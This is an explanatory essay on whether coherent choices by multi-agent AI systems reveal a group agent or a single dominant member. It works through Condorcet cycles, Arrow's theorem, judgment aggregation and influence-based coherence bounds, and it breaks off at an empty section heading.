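# The dictator confound: does coherent behaviour in a multi-agent AI system show a group agent or one dominant member?

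## Coherent groups and dominant members

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on a common task and produce a joint result. Each agent is usually a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) with its own instructions and access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People use these systems in scientific research, software engineering, healthcare, financial analysis and other fields (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of Collective AI*).

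Many of these systems have an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to other agents and usually issues the final output. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. When a programmer submits a change, the orchestrator sends one subagent to look for security holes, another to check the tests and others to look at style and architecture. It then combines their findings into a single review.

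When the outputs of a multi-agent AI system fit together over many decisions, some researchers describe the whole system as one rational agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ascribe collective agency to a group when they can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), borrowing from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, suggests that AI agents could form group agents, which have beliefs and goals of their own and act on them rationally.

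The dictator confound is a rival explanation of the same behaviour. A group's choices may fit together because one dominant member makes them.

### What a coherence test measures

Coherence is the property that a system's choices or judgments fit together. A coherence test is a set of choices or questions that a tester puts to a system to see whether its answers do. The usual test for choices is transitivity: a system that picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* should also pick *a* over *c*. If it picks *c* over *a*, its preferences run in a cycle. ("Prefers" means no more here than "picks, when offered both".)

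*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a cycle with a model that must compare three military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It may justify each verdict well, but it cannot have reached all three by ranking the targets and avoiding the worse one, because no set of wrongness scores fits all three verdicts. Cycles can also cost money. A chooser that prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* will pay a little each time to swap *a* for *c*, *c* for *b*, and *b* for *a*, ending with the option it started with and less money.

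Testers use many triples of options because a single triple is weak evidence of coherence. A system that flips a coin for every pair avoids a cycle three times in four, since only two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. *Utility Engineering* (2025) drew triples at random from the pairwise choices of 23 language models and computed the probability of a cycle, which fell as the models grew larger.

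A tester can ask a multi-agent system the same questions they would ask a single agent and record only its final answers. Those answers alone may not show whether coherent behaviour comes from the group or from one dominant member.

### Three agents and a cycle

Suppose three agents must decide what to do about a software fault. They can (*a*) patch it, (*b*) rewrite the module or (*c*) roll back to the last working version. They vote on two options at a time.

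| | Ranking | *a* or *b*? | *b* or *c*? | *c* or *a*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | *a, b, c* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Agent 2 | *b, c, a* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Agent 3 | *c, a, b* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
| Majority | none | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Agent 1 alone | *a, b, c* | *a* | *b* | *a* |

Agents 1 and 3 form a majority for *a* over *b*, agents 1 and 2 for *b* over *c*, and agents 2 and 3 for *c* over *a*. The group therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each agent does. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses it to warn researchers who treat a mixed population as one representative chooser that this chooser can fail even a weak test of transitivity when every person in the population passes it.

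If agent 1 decides alone, the group picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*, and the cycle disappears. A tester who sees only the group's picks now records a coherent chooser, even though agents 2 and 3 have the same preferences as before and still disagree with agent 1 and with each other. This is the simplest form of the dictator confound.

If one member's preferences determine every decision, the group's coherence is that member's coherence. The group's choices then give no reason to attribute goals to the group itself, because they reflect the goals of one agent that the other members serve.

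Judgments of fact can go wrong in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts judging whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration in 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will be free of ice. Expert 1 says yes to all three. Expert 2 says yes only to the first, and expert 3 says yes only to the second. Each expert's judgments are consistent, but different majorities hold that greenhouse gases will exceed the concentration, that the ocean will be free of ice if they do, and that it will not be free of ice. The group's judgments would be consistent if expert 1 alone decided them.

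A single decider can make a group more coherent only if its own choices are coherent, and the evidence on single language models is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a separate ranking to the choices of each of seven models in each of four subject areas. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models also passed transitivity checks. Wasson and colleagues found much less consistency in five models choosing between moral violations. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single order even weakly, and only 8 did when the model had to favour the higher-ranked option at least nine times in ten. Some of the difference comes from the measures used, since a ranking can predict most choices even if a few pairs of options don't fit a single order. Wasson and colleagues also read each choice from the model's first word,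 before any reasoning. A current model in charge of a group could therefore make the group's choices considerably more coherent, but the group would also inherit the model's inconsistencies.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers one explanation for such lapses, which is that a model's choices may come from several competing orderings. Repeated questions to one model can then produce the kind of cycle that Condorcet found among three people.

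Averaging can hide incoherence. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models came out with a transitive ranking, but these rankings matched none of the individual sets of choices. Similarly, pooling many runs of a multi-agent system before looking for cycles could produce a coherent ranking that was not present in any single run.

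### Profiles, rules and dictators

"Decides alone" needs a more precise definition, because an agent can get its way once without ruling the group. The terms used here come from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones.

A profile is a list of what every member prefers or judges at one time, such as the three rankings in the table. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into one group preference or judgment. Dietrich and List write the rule as *F*, so the group's judgment is *J* = *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ), where *J*₁ to *J*ₙ are the judgments of the *n* members. Taking the median of the members' estimates and copying agent 1 are both aggregation rules.

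A dictator is a member whose strict preference becomes the group's in every possible profile, whatever the others prefer. Where the dictator is indifferent, the others may settle the matter. Three options allow six rankings without ties, so three agents have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles, and one decision shows what the group does in only one of them.

A group might follow the majority and use agent 1's ranking only when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Given the profile in the table, this group adopts *a, b, c*, as it would if agent 1 were a dictator. But if agents 2 and 3 both ranked the options *b, c, a*, the group would adopt that ranking over agent 1's objection. Agent 1's only special power is to resolve cycles. This difference from a dictator matters because Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns the whole rule, not any single decision. It shows that under certain conditions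 only a dictator can guarantee a coherent group ranking.

Dietrich and List point out that an aggregation rule can be informal, as when animals in a group "vote" on a direction of travel by setting off, and they mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application. A multi-agent system may therefore have an aggregation rule that nobody wrote down. Because language models can give different outputs to the same input, the rule for a system built from them may at best give only a probability for each group decision, given the profile.

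### Dictator, vote counter, persuader

Suppose an orchestrator announces that the group ranks the options *a, b, c*, which is also the orchestrator's own ranking. The orchestrator looks like a dictator, and it may be one, since it might have announced its own ranking whatever the other agents wanted.

The orchestrator may also be a vote counter, an agent that announces the group's decision but only tallies the others' votes. If it counted the votes of three workers, two of whom ranked the options *a, b, c*, the match with its own ranking is a coincidence. It would have announced *c, b, a* if those two workers had ranked the options that way, and a change in its own preferences would not have affected the result.

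The orchestrator may instead have persuaded other members before the vote. If agent 1 in the table is the orchestrator and convinces agent 3 that *a, b, c* is the better ranking, the new profile yields *a* over *b* by two votes to one, *b* over *c* unanimously, and *a* over *c* by two votes to one. The group has followed the majority on every pair, and agent 1 has got the ranking it wanted. A persuader has power because it can change the profile, even when the aggregation rule treats all members alike.

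This kind of persuasion is common among language-model agents. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents often revised their solutions after reading their peers' reasoning, so a majority in one round may not hold in the next.

Workers can also influence the orchestrator, which may read their reports, change its mind, and then impose its new view. By the definition above it can still be a dictator, since its preference at the moment of decision becomes the group's, even though the workers helped to form it. An agent can have complete control over the final step and fairly little over how the members, itself included, formed their preferences. A claim that some agent dictates therefore has to specify the moment at which the preference profile holds.

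### Who decides in practice

The question matters in practice because builders often give one agent the last word. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents and sorted them by how they made group decisions. The most common method, which they called "dictatorial", gives a single agent, often chosen in advance, the right to ratify the decision. Designers called this agent the leader, commander, judge or planner. The other main method was plurality voting. The label "dictatorial" is looser here than in the formal definition, because Zhao and colleagues allow their dictator to take advice. They also classified systems by design, so the survey doesn't show whether the agent in charge ever overrode the others.

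That survey covers early systems, from the first years of language-model agents, but designers still favour a central agent. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems in its field settle on an answer by majority vote, by consensus or through a judge. *InconLens* (2026) calls centralized systems one of the most widely used architectures in practice. Anthropic advises developers to start with an orchestrator and subagents in most cases, because this design handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead.

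*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes centralized designs, where one orchestrator holds decision authority over the whole collaboration, from distributed ones, where agents pass work directly to each other and decide locally. But even a loosely organized group can rely on a single decider. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents hunting for software vulnerabilities shared a forum and reviewed each other's finds, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on which finds were new and valid. No recent source gives a count comparable to that of Zhao and colleagues, so their "most common" finding is established only for 2024.

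A design diagram rarely shows what role the central agent plays. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three agents analyse a question independently, and a merging model compares their analyses and issues one final answer. That model could be weighing the arguments, counting the answers or giving the answer it would have reached alone.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this ambiguity. They took 118 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had a model write four reviews of each. Three vague reviews argued against the decision the submission had actually received, and one detailed review argued for it. An agent acting as area chair read everything and made a recommendation. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision.

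Across eight models, the chair's final decision went with the vague majority 48% of the time. A chair might side with the majority because it shares their opinion of the paper, not because it is counting votes. Xie and colleagues therefore also showed the models each paper without any reviews, and 31% of those decisions pointed the same way. The difference between the two rates measures how much the reviews moved decisions toward the majority. Although all the models had the same role and instructions, the difference ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5, which on average decided as it would have alone, to 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3. In a smaller trial with four models, the effect of the reviews also grew with the size of the majority.

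It was also unclear whether the program chair, which issued the decision, actually made it. Its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Both agents had read the same documents, so they would have agreed fairly often without any deference. But when Xie and colleagues told the program chair to decide independently, and to override recommendations based only on a vote count, the two still agreed in 891 of 939 cases.

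## Why the impossibility theorems link coherence to a single decider

The three agents with the software fault ended in a cycle because they voted by majority. Another rule might avoid that cycle, but in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under conditions that look mild, only a rule that copies one member avoids incoherence in every case. His theorem is the main reason to suspect that a coherent group has a dominant member.

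### Arrow's theorem

The theorem applies to a group with a finite number of members, at least two, that must rank three or more options. Each member has a complete and transitive ranking of its own, and in the version given here these rankings contain no ties. Arrow's conditions on the group's aggregation rule are:

- It accepts every possible profile of such rankings.
- It respects unanimity, so if every member ranks *x* above *y*, the group does too.
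- It ranks each pair independently of other options. The group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each member orders *x* and *y*.
- It always produces a transitive and complete group ranking.

As Grossi (2021) states the theorem in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, a rule meets all of these conditions if and only if it is a dictatorship. It is surprising that no other rule meets them, but easy to see why a dictatorship does. The dictator is one of the members in any unanimous vote, the dictator's order of *x* and *y* does not depend on a third option, and the group's ranking is coherent because the dictator's is.

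The group that follows the majority, and uses agent 1's ranking only to resolve cycles, violates independence, the least familiar condition. In the cyclic profile from the software example, the group places patching (*a*) above rolling back (*c*), as agent 1 does. If agent 3 changes its ranking from *c, a, b* to *c, b, a*, the majority has a consistent ranking, *b, c, a*. The group then places rolling back above patching, although no agent has changed how it ranks those two options relative to each other.

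### How control shrinks to one member

The proof uses coalitions, which are sets of one or more members. A coalition is decisive for *x* over *y* if the group ranks *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the coalition does. It is simply called decisive if this holds for every pair of options. Unanimity makes the whole group decisive. The proof shows that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition, so repeating this step leads to a single decisive member.

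A coalition wins on a single pair against everyone else if the group ranks *a* above *b* whenever the coalition's members do and all outsiders rank *b* above *a*. In one such profile, the members rank the options in the order *a, b, c*, while every outsider puts *b* first and orders *a* and *c* either way. The group ranks *a* above *b* because the coalition wins on that pair, and *b* above *c* because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks *a* above *c*. By independence, this result doesn't depend on where anyone ranks *b*, so the group ranks *a* above *c* whenever the coalition does, whatever the outsiders think. Winning on *a* over *b* against everyone else therefore makes the coalition decisive for *a* over *c*.

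A similar profile shows that the coalition is also decisive for *c* over *b*. If the coalition's members rank the options *c, a, b* and every outsider puts *a* last, the group ranks *c* above *a* because everyone does, and *a* above *b* because the coalition is decisive for that pair. The group must then rank *c* above *b*, even if every outsider prefers *b*. Repeating these two steps from each new pair shows that the coalition is decisive for all pairs. Grossi calls this result the contagion lemma.

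Suppose that agents 1 and 2 are decisive together. In the cyclic profile, agent 1 ranks the options *a, b, c*, agent 2 ranks them *b, c, a*, and agent 3 ranks them *c, a, b*. Agents 1 and 2 both rank *b* above *c*, so the group does too. If the group also ranks *a* above *c*, it agrees with agent 1 against both others. If it does not, then *b* is above *c* and *c* is at least level with *a*, so the group ranks *b* above *a*, which only agent 2 does. Either way, the group ranking matches one agent's on a pair where both others disagree. By independence, it does so whenever the agents split the same way on that pair. By the contagion lemma, that agent is then decisive for every pair, which makes it a dictator.

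The same argument works for any decisive coalition of two or more members. Suppose the coalition is split into two parts, where one part has agent 1's ranking, the other has agent 2's, and everyone outside the coalition has agent 3's. One of the two parts must then be decisive. Since the group is finite, repeated splitting ends with a single decisive member.

Grossi's own proof is slightly different and makes it easy to see why majority voting fails. He shows that the members shared by two decisive coalitions must also form a decisive coalition. Among three agents, any two make a majority, so {1, 2} and {2, 3} would both be decisive. Agent 2, the only member they share, would then have to be decisive alone, but agents 1 and 3 can outvote agent 2.

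Both proofs use transitivity to turn control over some pairs into control over others. If the group's preferences could contain cycles, power would not have to concentrate in this way.

### The dilemma for judgments

Majority judgments of fact can also contradict each other, as they did for the three climate experts. Suppose three agents review a patch, and all accept that they should deploy it if and only if it is tested and reversible.

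| | Tested? | Reversible? | Deploy (if both)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority verdicts are that the patch is tested, that it is reversible, and that the group should not deploy it. Together, these verdicts contradict the policy that every agent accepts. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant breached it, while most judges find the defendant not liable.

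List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. They required the rule to accept every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments. They also required anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if members exchange their sets of judgments. Finally, they required systematicity, meaning that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions. If exactly the same agents accept "tested" and "reversible", the group must accept both or reject both. List and Pettit proved that no rule that meets these conditions always gives the group a set of judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

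Their theorem doesn't by itself show that a coherent group has a dictator. Anonymity rules out every unequal arrangement, including dictatorship, so a coherent group might have given up anonymity without giving one member all the power, or it might have given up another condition. List and Pettit treat appointing a single authority as one of several ways to avoid the impossibility. They think it more realistic that the authority would step in only when the members' combined judgments conflict, much as agent 1 does in the group that uses agent 1's ranking to resolve cycles.

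In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) replaced anonymity with weaker conditions and reached a stronger conclusion. Their two theorems differ in how uniformly the rule must treat propositions and how closely the propositions must be connected.

One of the theorems keeps systematicity as a condition and shows that the group must either copy one member's judgments or always adopt the opposite. A unanimity condition rules out the second possibility. The theorem needs only modest connections among the propositions. Some set of at least three must be minimally inconsistent, meaning that it is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one proposition is removed. Some minimally inconsistent set must also become consistent when an even number of its members are negated. The patch example meets both conditions. "Tested", "reversible" and "not both" cannot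 all be true, but any two of them can, and negating "tested" and "reversible" makes the set consistent.

The other theorem replaces systematicity with independence, which lets the group use different rules for different propositions as long as it judges each one only by the votes on it. Together with unanimity, independence again leaves only dictatorships, but the propositions must be more tightly connected. Any proposition must be reachable from any other through a chain of inferences, each of which may use further propositions from the set as premises.

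The patch example fails this stricter requirement, because no chain leads from "not tested" back to a positive judgment. The group could therefore adopt a rule of accepting a proposition only if all three agents accept it, and rejecting it otherwise. In the table, it would answer no to all three questions, which is consistent. Every agent would have a veto, but none would be a dictator. This rule violates systematicity, because a single vote is enough to reject a proposition but not to accept one.

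Rankings do meet the stricter requirement. If each comparison, such as "*a* is better than *b*", counts as a proposition, chains of inference connect all the comparisons among three or more options. Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem from their own theorem in this way. The case for a dictator therefore depends partly on what a tester asks. If a group satisfies independence and unanimity, guaranteed coherence implies a dictator when the group ranks three options, but not when it answers the three patch questions.

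### Groups that weigh probabilities

Neither rankings nor yes-or-no judgments include degrees of uncertainty. Economists often model a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser. It assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each outcome, which is a number representing how much it values that outcome. It then chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities.

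*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) adapts an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler that shows how hard it is to build a group agent of this kind. Two gentlemen must decide whether to fight a duel, and both give not fighting a utility of 0. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Gentleman 1 values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. Gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so his is 0.85, and both want to fight.

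If the group averages the two men's beliefs and values, it gives each man a 50% chance of winning. A victory for gentleman 1 has a group utility of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and a victory for gentleman 2 has a group utility of (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. The duel's expected utility for the group is therefore −0.75, so the group refuses to fight although both members want to. If it instead copied one man's beliefs and values, it would choose to fight, as both men prefer.

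In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that only dictatorial rules for forming a group's beliefs satisfy the following assumptions. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group adopts any belief that all its members share. It never chooses an action when another would be better for some members and worse for none, as judged by the members themselves. This result is narrower than Arrow's because its dictator controls the group's beliefs but not necessarily its values.

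Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, started from preferences between actions and required both the members and the group to be expected-utility maximisers. He found that fairly weak unanimity conditions lead to a form of dictatorship when the members' beliefs or values are sufficiently diverse, meaning that no member's probabilities, or no member's utilities, are a weighted combination of the others' (plus a constant, in the case of utilities). Without this diversity, the group may have other options. A stronger unanimity condition requires the group to prefer an action if at least one member prefers it and no member objects. Even dictatorship fails this condition unless the members' probabilities or utilities are identical, because a group that copies one member ignores everyone else when that member is indifferent.

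The unanimity conditions can be challenged because people may agree on a choice while holding conflicting beliefs. The two gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about who would win, and Dietrich, following Mongin's later work, calls such agreement spurious. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimity only in a narrower class of cases, which allows the group to average beliefs and values without a dictator.

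### From "coherent" to "has a dictator"

Arrow's theorem allows the suspicion about coherent groups to be written as an argument:

1. The group forms its preferences over three or more options by applying a fixed aggregation rule to its members' complete and transitive rankings.
2. The rule accepts every possible profile of such rankings.
3. The rule respects unanimity.
4. The rule ranks each pair of options independently of the others.
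5. The group's preferences are transitive and complete in every profile.
6. Any rule that satisfies premises 1 to 5 is a dictatorship (Arrow's theorem).
7. Therefore, one of the members is a dictator.

The argument is valid, but a coherence test provides direct evidence for only part of premise 5. The conclusion also depends on each of the other conditions, because if any one of them fails, a group can meet all the rest without having a dictator.

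| Condition that fails | A group without a dictator that meets the rest |
|---|---|
| Three or more options | Three agents choose between two options by majority |
| Every profile | Three agents that never rank *b* last vote by majority |
| Unanimity | A fixed instruction makes the group's ranking *a, b, c*, whatever the agents prefer |
| Independence | The group follows the majority and uses agent 1's ranking to resolve cycles |
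| Transitivity | Three agents vote by majority on each pair |
| Completeness | The group ranks one option above another only if every agent does |

Of these six groups, only the one that gives up transitivity produces cycles, so the other five would pass any test that looks for them. The group with a fixed instruction is a particular concern for multi-agent AI systems, because a designer can write a list of priorities into the orchestrator's instructions. The group's choices would then be coherent because of the designer, not because of any member's preferences or any process of combining them.

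Premise 1 may also fail, because language models' choices don't always fit a single ranking. Coherent aggregation is no easier in that case, because, as List and Pettit note, their impossibility result still holds if the rule must also handle members with inconsistent judgments. But the failure weakens the inference from a coherent group to a dictator, because a group that copied an incoherent member would not be coherent either.

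Independence is doubtful when an orchestrator reads full reports from the other agents, because what they write about one option may affect how the orchestrator compares two others. A tester can make independence more plausible by presenting each pair in a fresh run and never mentioning the third option. Under these conditions, the group that relies on agent 1 to resolve cycles could not do so, because it would never see the votes on all three pairs together. It would follow the majority on each pair, and its answers could form a cycle.

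Even then, premise 5 applies to every profile, while a test covers only some. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) call a rule collectively rational for a property, such as transitivity, only if the group is guaranteed to have that property whenever all its members do. Majority voting among three agents does not guarantee transitivity, but it produces a transitive ranking of three options in 204 of the 216 possible profiles. In any of those 204, a tester would find the group coherent even though it has no dictator. Arrow later remarked that most voting systems will not work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all of them can work badly at times.

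With more options, there are soon too many profiles to test. Three agents can rank ten options in about 48 quintillion combinations. Asking about many triples of options doesn't solve this, because all the triples belong to one profile if the agents' preferences stay the same. A hundred triples can stand in for a hundred profiles of three options only if the group handles every triple by the same rule. Approximate versions of Arrow's theorem can support conclusions from a high rate of coherence, but they need assumptions about how often each profile occurs.

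### When one member matches the group

A dictator must prevail in every possible profile of preferences, including those that never occur. A tester who knows the members' preferences can check whose ranking matches the group's in one run, but that run covers only one profile, so a match doesn't establish that the member is a dictator.

Such matches are common without a dictator. Majority voting among three agents gives agent 1's ranking in 102 of the 216 profiles, and the same holds for agents 2 and 3. Whenever three agents reach a ranking of three options by majority, at least one of them holds that ranking. Suppose the result is *a, b, c* and no agent holds it. Each agent must then reverse at least one pair, and no two can reverse the same pair, because two agents would form a majority. So each agent reverses exactly one pair, and one of them reverses only *a* and *c*. That agent would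 prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, which no transitive ranking allows. A tester who looks for a member that matches this group will therefore always find one, unless the group's preferences form a cycle.

The patch example can mislead in the same way. If the group takes a majority vote on "tested" and on "reversible" and works out the third answer from the policy, it answers yes to all three questions, as agent 1 does. But if agent 3 changed its mind about reversibility, the group would decide that the patch is not reversible and should not be deployed, even though agent 1 disagreed.

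Mongin's theorem seems better suited to a single run, because it concerns one fixed profile of preferences and doesn't require coherence across all profiles. But for the same reason it establishes less, since "dictatorship" then describes only how the group's preferences relate to one member's in that profile. It leaves open what the group would do if that member's preferences changed.

A mismatch can be more informative. If the group reliably ranks *c* above *a* while agent 1 strictly prefers *a*, agent 1 is not a dictator, however often the two have agreed before. The most useful profiles are those in which agent 1 disagrees with everyone else, since a dictator would win there and an ordinary voter would lose. If all of Arrow's conditions held, the contagion lemma would let us identify a dictator from a single such win on one pair. This inference fails without independence, because the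 group that uses agent 1's ranking to resolve cycles gives agent 1 such a win in the cyclic profile, although agent 1 is not a dictator.

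## How strongly a rate of coherence points to a dominant member

Arrow's theorem concerns groups that are coherent in every possible profile, but a real test measures the rate of coherence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks or questions and then carry out their choice. More capable models had cycles in fewer of the randomly drawn triples, as in *Utility Engineering*. Someone who ran the same test on a multi-agent system might find that 98% of its triples were coherent.

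The exact theorem implies little about such a group, because the cycle it guarantees when there is no dictator may occur in only one profile out of many millions. Approximate versions of the theorem connect the rate of coherence to how much power single members hold.

### Influence in four example systems

Suppose the members of a group choose between two options, and each votes independently at random. A member's influence is the probability that reversing its vote would reverse the group's decision. Penrose introduced this measure and Banzhaf later popularised it. It has played a role in several US court decisions, according to *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008).

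Four small systems show how much influence can vary behind the same arrangement, in which an orchestrator announces the group's decision:

- In the dictator system, the orchestrator and four workers vote, but only the orchestrator's vote counts.
- In the heavy-vote system, the orchestrator has three votes and four workers have one each. An option needs four of the seven votes to win.
- In the majority system, the orchestrator and four workers have one vote each.
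- In the vote-counter system, five workers have one vote each, and the orchestrator only tallies them.

The orchestrator's influence is 1 in the dictator system, because reversing its vote always reverses the decision, and 0 in the vote-counter system, because it has no vote.

In the majority system, the orchestrator's vote decides the outcome only when the four workers split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns of worker votes, so its influence is 6/16 = 0.375, the same as each worker's. Even splits are rarer in larger groups, so with 101 equal voters, each has an influence of only about 0.08.

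In the heavy-vote system, the orchestrator wins if at least one of the four workers votes with it, so its vote decides the outcome unless the workers are unanimous. They are unanimous in 2 of their 16 possible voting patterns, which gives the orchestrator an influence of 14/16 = 0.875. A worker's vote decides the outcome only when the other three workers all oppose the orchestrator, so each worker has an influence of 1/8 = 0.125.

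### From noise stability to a rate of coherence

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability that a group ranks three options coherently. The formula uses noise stability, a measure of how well a decision survives errors in the votes. Noise stability compares the decision the group's rule gives for a random pattern of votes with the decision it gives for a copy in which each vote has a fixed chance of changing sides. It equals the probability that the two decisions match minus the probability that they differ.

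The connection with cycles becomes clear if the group answers three yes-or-no questions: "*a* over *b*?", "*b* over *c*?" and "*c* over *a*?" The group's preferences form a cycle if it gives the same answer to all three, which a single member with a consistent ranking never does. Of the six possible rankings, only *a, b, c* and *c, b, a* give the same answer to the first two questions. A member with a random ranking therefore answers those two questions alike one time in three and differently two times in three. The votes on one question look like a very noisy, reversed copy of the votes on the other, with a correlation of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

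If *S* is the rule's noise stability at this correlation, Kalai's formula is:

probability of a coherent outcome = 3/4 − 3/4 × *S*

A coherent group gives two answers of one kind and one of the other, so exactly two of the three pairs of questions receive different answers, whereas in a cycle all three answers are the same and no pair differs. If *P* is the probability of a coherent outcome and *D* is the probability that the group answers a given pair of questions differently, then 3*D* = 2*P*. Since *S* = 1 − 2*D*, *P* = 3/4 − 3/4 × *S*. This assumes that members choose their rankings independently, that all six rankings are equally likely, and that the group applies one rule to all three questions.

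A dictator's noise stability *S* at this correlation is −1/3, because the group's answers vary exactly as one member's do. For this value, the formula gives a coherence rate of 1. For a group that flips a coin for every question, *S* is 0 and the rate is 0.75. For a very large group that votes by majority, *S* is about −0.216 and the rate is about 0.912, a figure Guilbaud calculated in 1952. Smaller groups that vote by majority have slightly higher rates, such as 0.944 for three agents.

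The rates for the example systems can also be found by counting. Five members can rank three options in 7,776 ways, or profiles. For majorities to support *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, each of these preferences needs at least three votes, making at least nine in total. Each member's ranking supports only one or two of the preferences, so five members can supply at most ten votes. This cycle occurs in 270 profiles, and the reverse cycle occurs in another 270. The majority system and the vote-counter system are therefore incoherent in 540 of 7,776 profiles, or 6.9%, and coherent in 93.1%.

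Suppose the orchestrator in the heavy-vote system ranks the options *a, b, c*. The group's preferences form a cycle only if the workers overrule the orchestrator on *a* and *c* but on neither of the other pairs. The probability that all four workers put *c* above *a* is 1/16. When they do, the probability that there is no other pair on which they all disagree with the orchestrator is 50/81. Cycles therefore occur in 1/16 × 50/81 = 3.9% of profiles, and the system is coherent in the other 96.1%.

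| System | Orchestrator's influence | Each worker's influence | Coherent profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Heavy-vote | 0.875 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Majority | 0.375 | 0.375 | 93.1% |
| Vote-counter | 0 | 0.375 | 93.1% |

The rate of coherence changes little when one member's power changes a lot. The orchestrator has more than twice as much influence in the heavy-vote system as in the majority system, but the rates differ by only three percentage points. The rate also can't show whether the orchestrator votes at all, since it is the same in the majority and vote-counter systems.

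### Why a high rate requires an influential member

If a rule treats all options alike, and a member's switch to an option never makes that option lose, Kalai's formula can be rewritten in terms of influence. The rate of coherence is then 3/4, plus a quarter of the sum of the members' squared influences, plus a remainder of less than three percentage points.

Squaring gives large influences more weight than small ones. A dictator's influence of 1 contributes the full quarter, which brings the rate to 100%. In the majority system, the squares of the five influences of 0.375 add up to 0.70, and in the heavy-vote system the sum is 0.83. As members are added to a majority vote, the sum of squares falls towards 0.64, even though the total influence keeps growing.

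If every member has only a small influence, no rule can avoid cycles much more often than majority voting among many members does. This follows from the Majority Is Stablest theorem, which Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in 2005 in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. Any advantage another rule has over majority voting vanishes as the largest influence shrinks. Roughly, many small and independent contributions add up to a bell curve, and cutting that curve in the middle, as majority voting does, gives the most stable decisions.

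A large group whose members vote at random and which is coherent in, for example, 95% of profiles must therefore have at least one member with substantial influence, however large the group is. But that member need not be a dictator, and there may be several such members. If a group of a thousand leaves every decision to a committee of three that votes by majority, the group is coherent in 94.4% of profiles, and each committee member has an influence of 0.5. The figure of 0.912 doesn't work as a threshold in small groups, because even equal members have a good deal of influence there, and a group of five equal voters already exceeds it.

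Coherence rates close to 100% support a stronger conclusion. Kalai proved that if a rule gives both options in each pair an equal chance of winning and produces cycles in only a small fraction of profiles, it nearly always follows one member, or nearly always does the opposite of what that member wants. The fraction of vote patterns that are exceptions is at most proportional to the fraction of profiles with cycles. By the estimates in O'Donnell's article, a rule that is coherent 99% of the time has exceptions in at most roughly 2% of vote patterns.

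If a group of five voters uses the same rule for every pair of options, and that rule treats the options alike, the group's true rate of coherence can't lie between 96.1% and 100%. The heavy-vote system departs from the orchestrator's vote in only 2 of the 32 voting patterns, when all four workers oppose it. No rule that treats the options alike can come closer to a dictatorship without being one, because an exception for one pattern requires another for the pattern with every vote reversed.

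### Groups that favour some options

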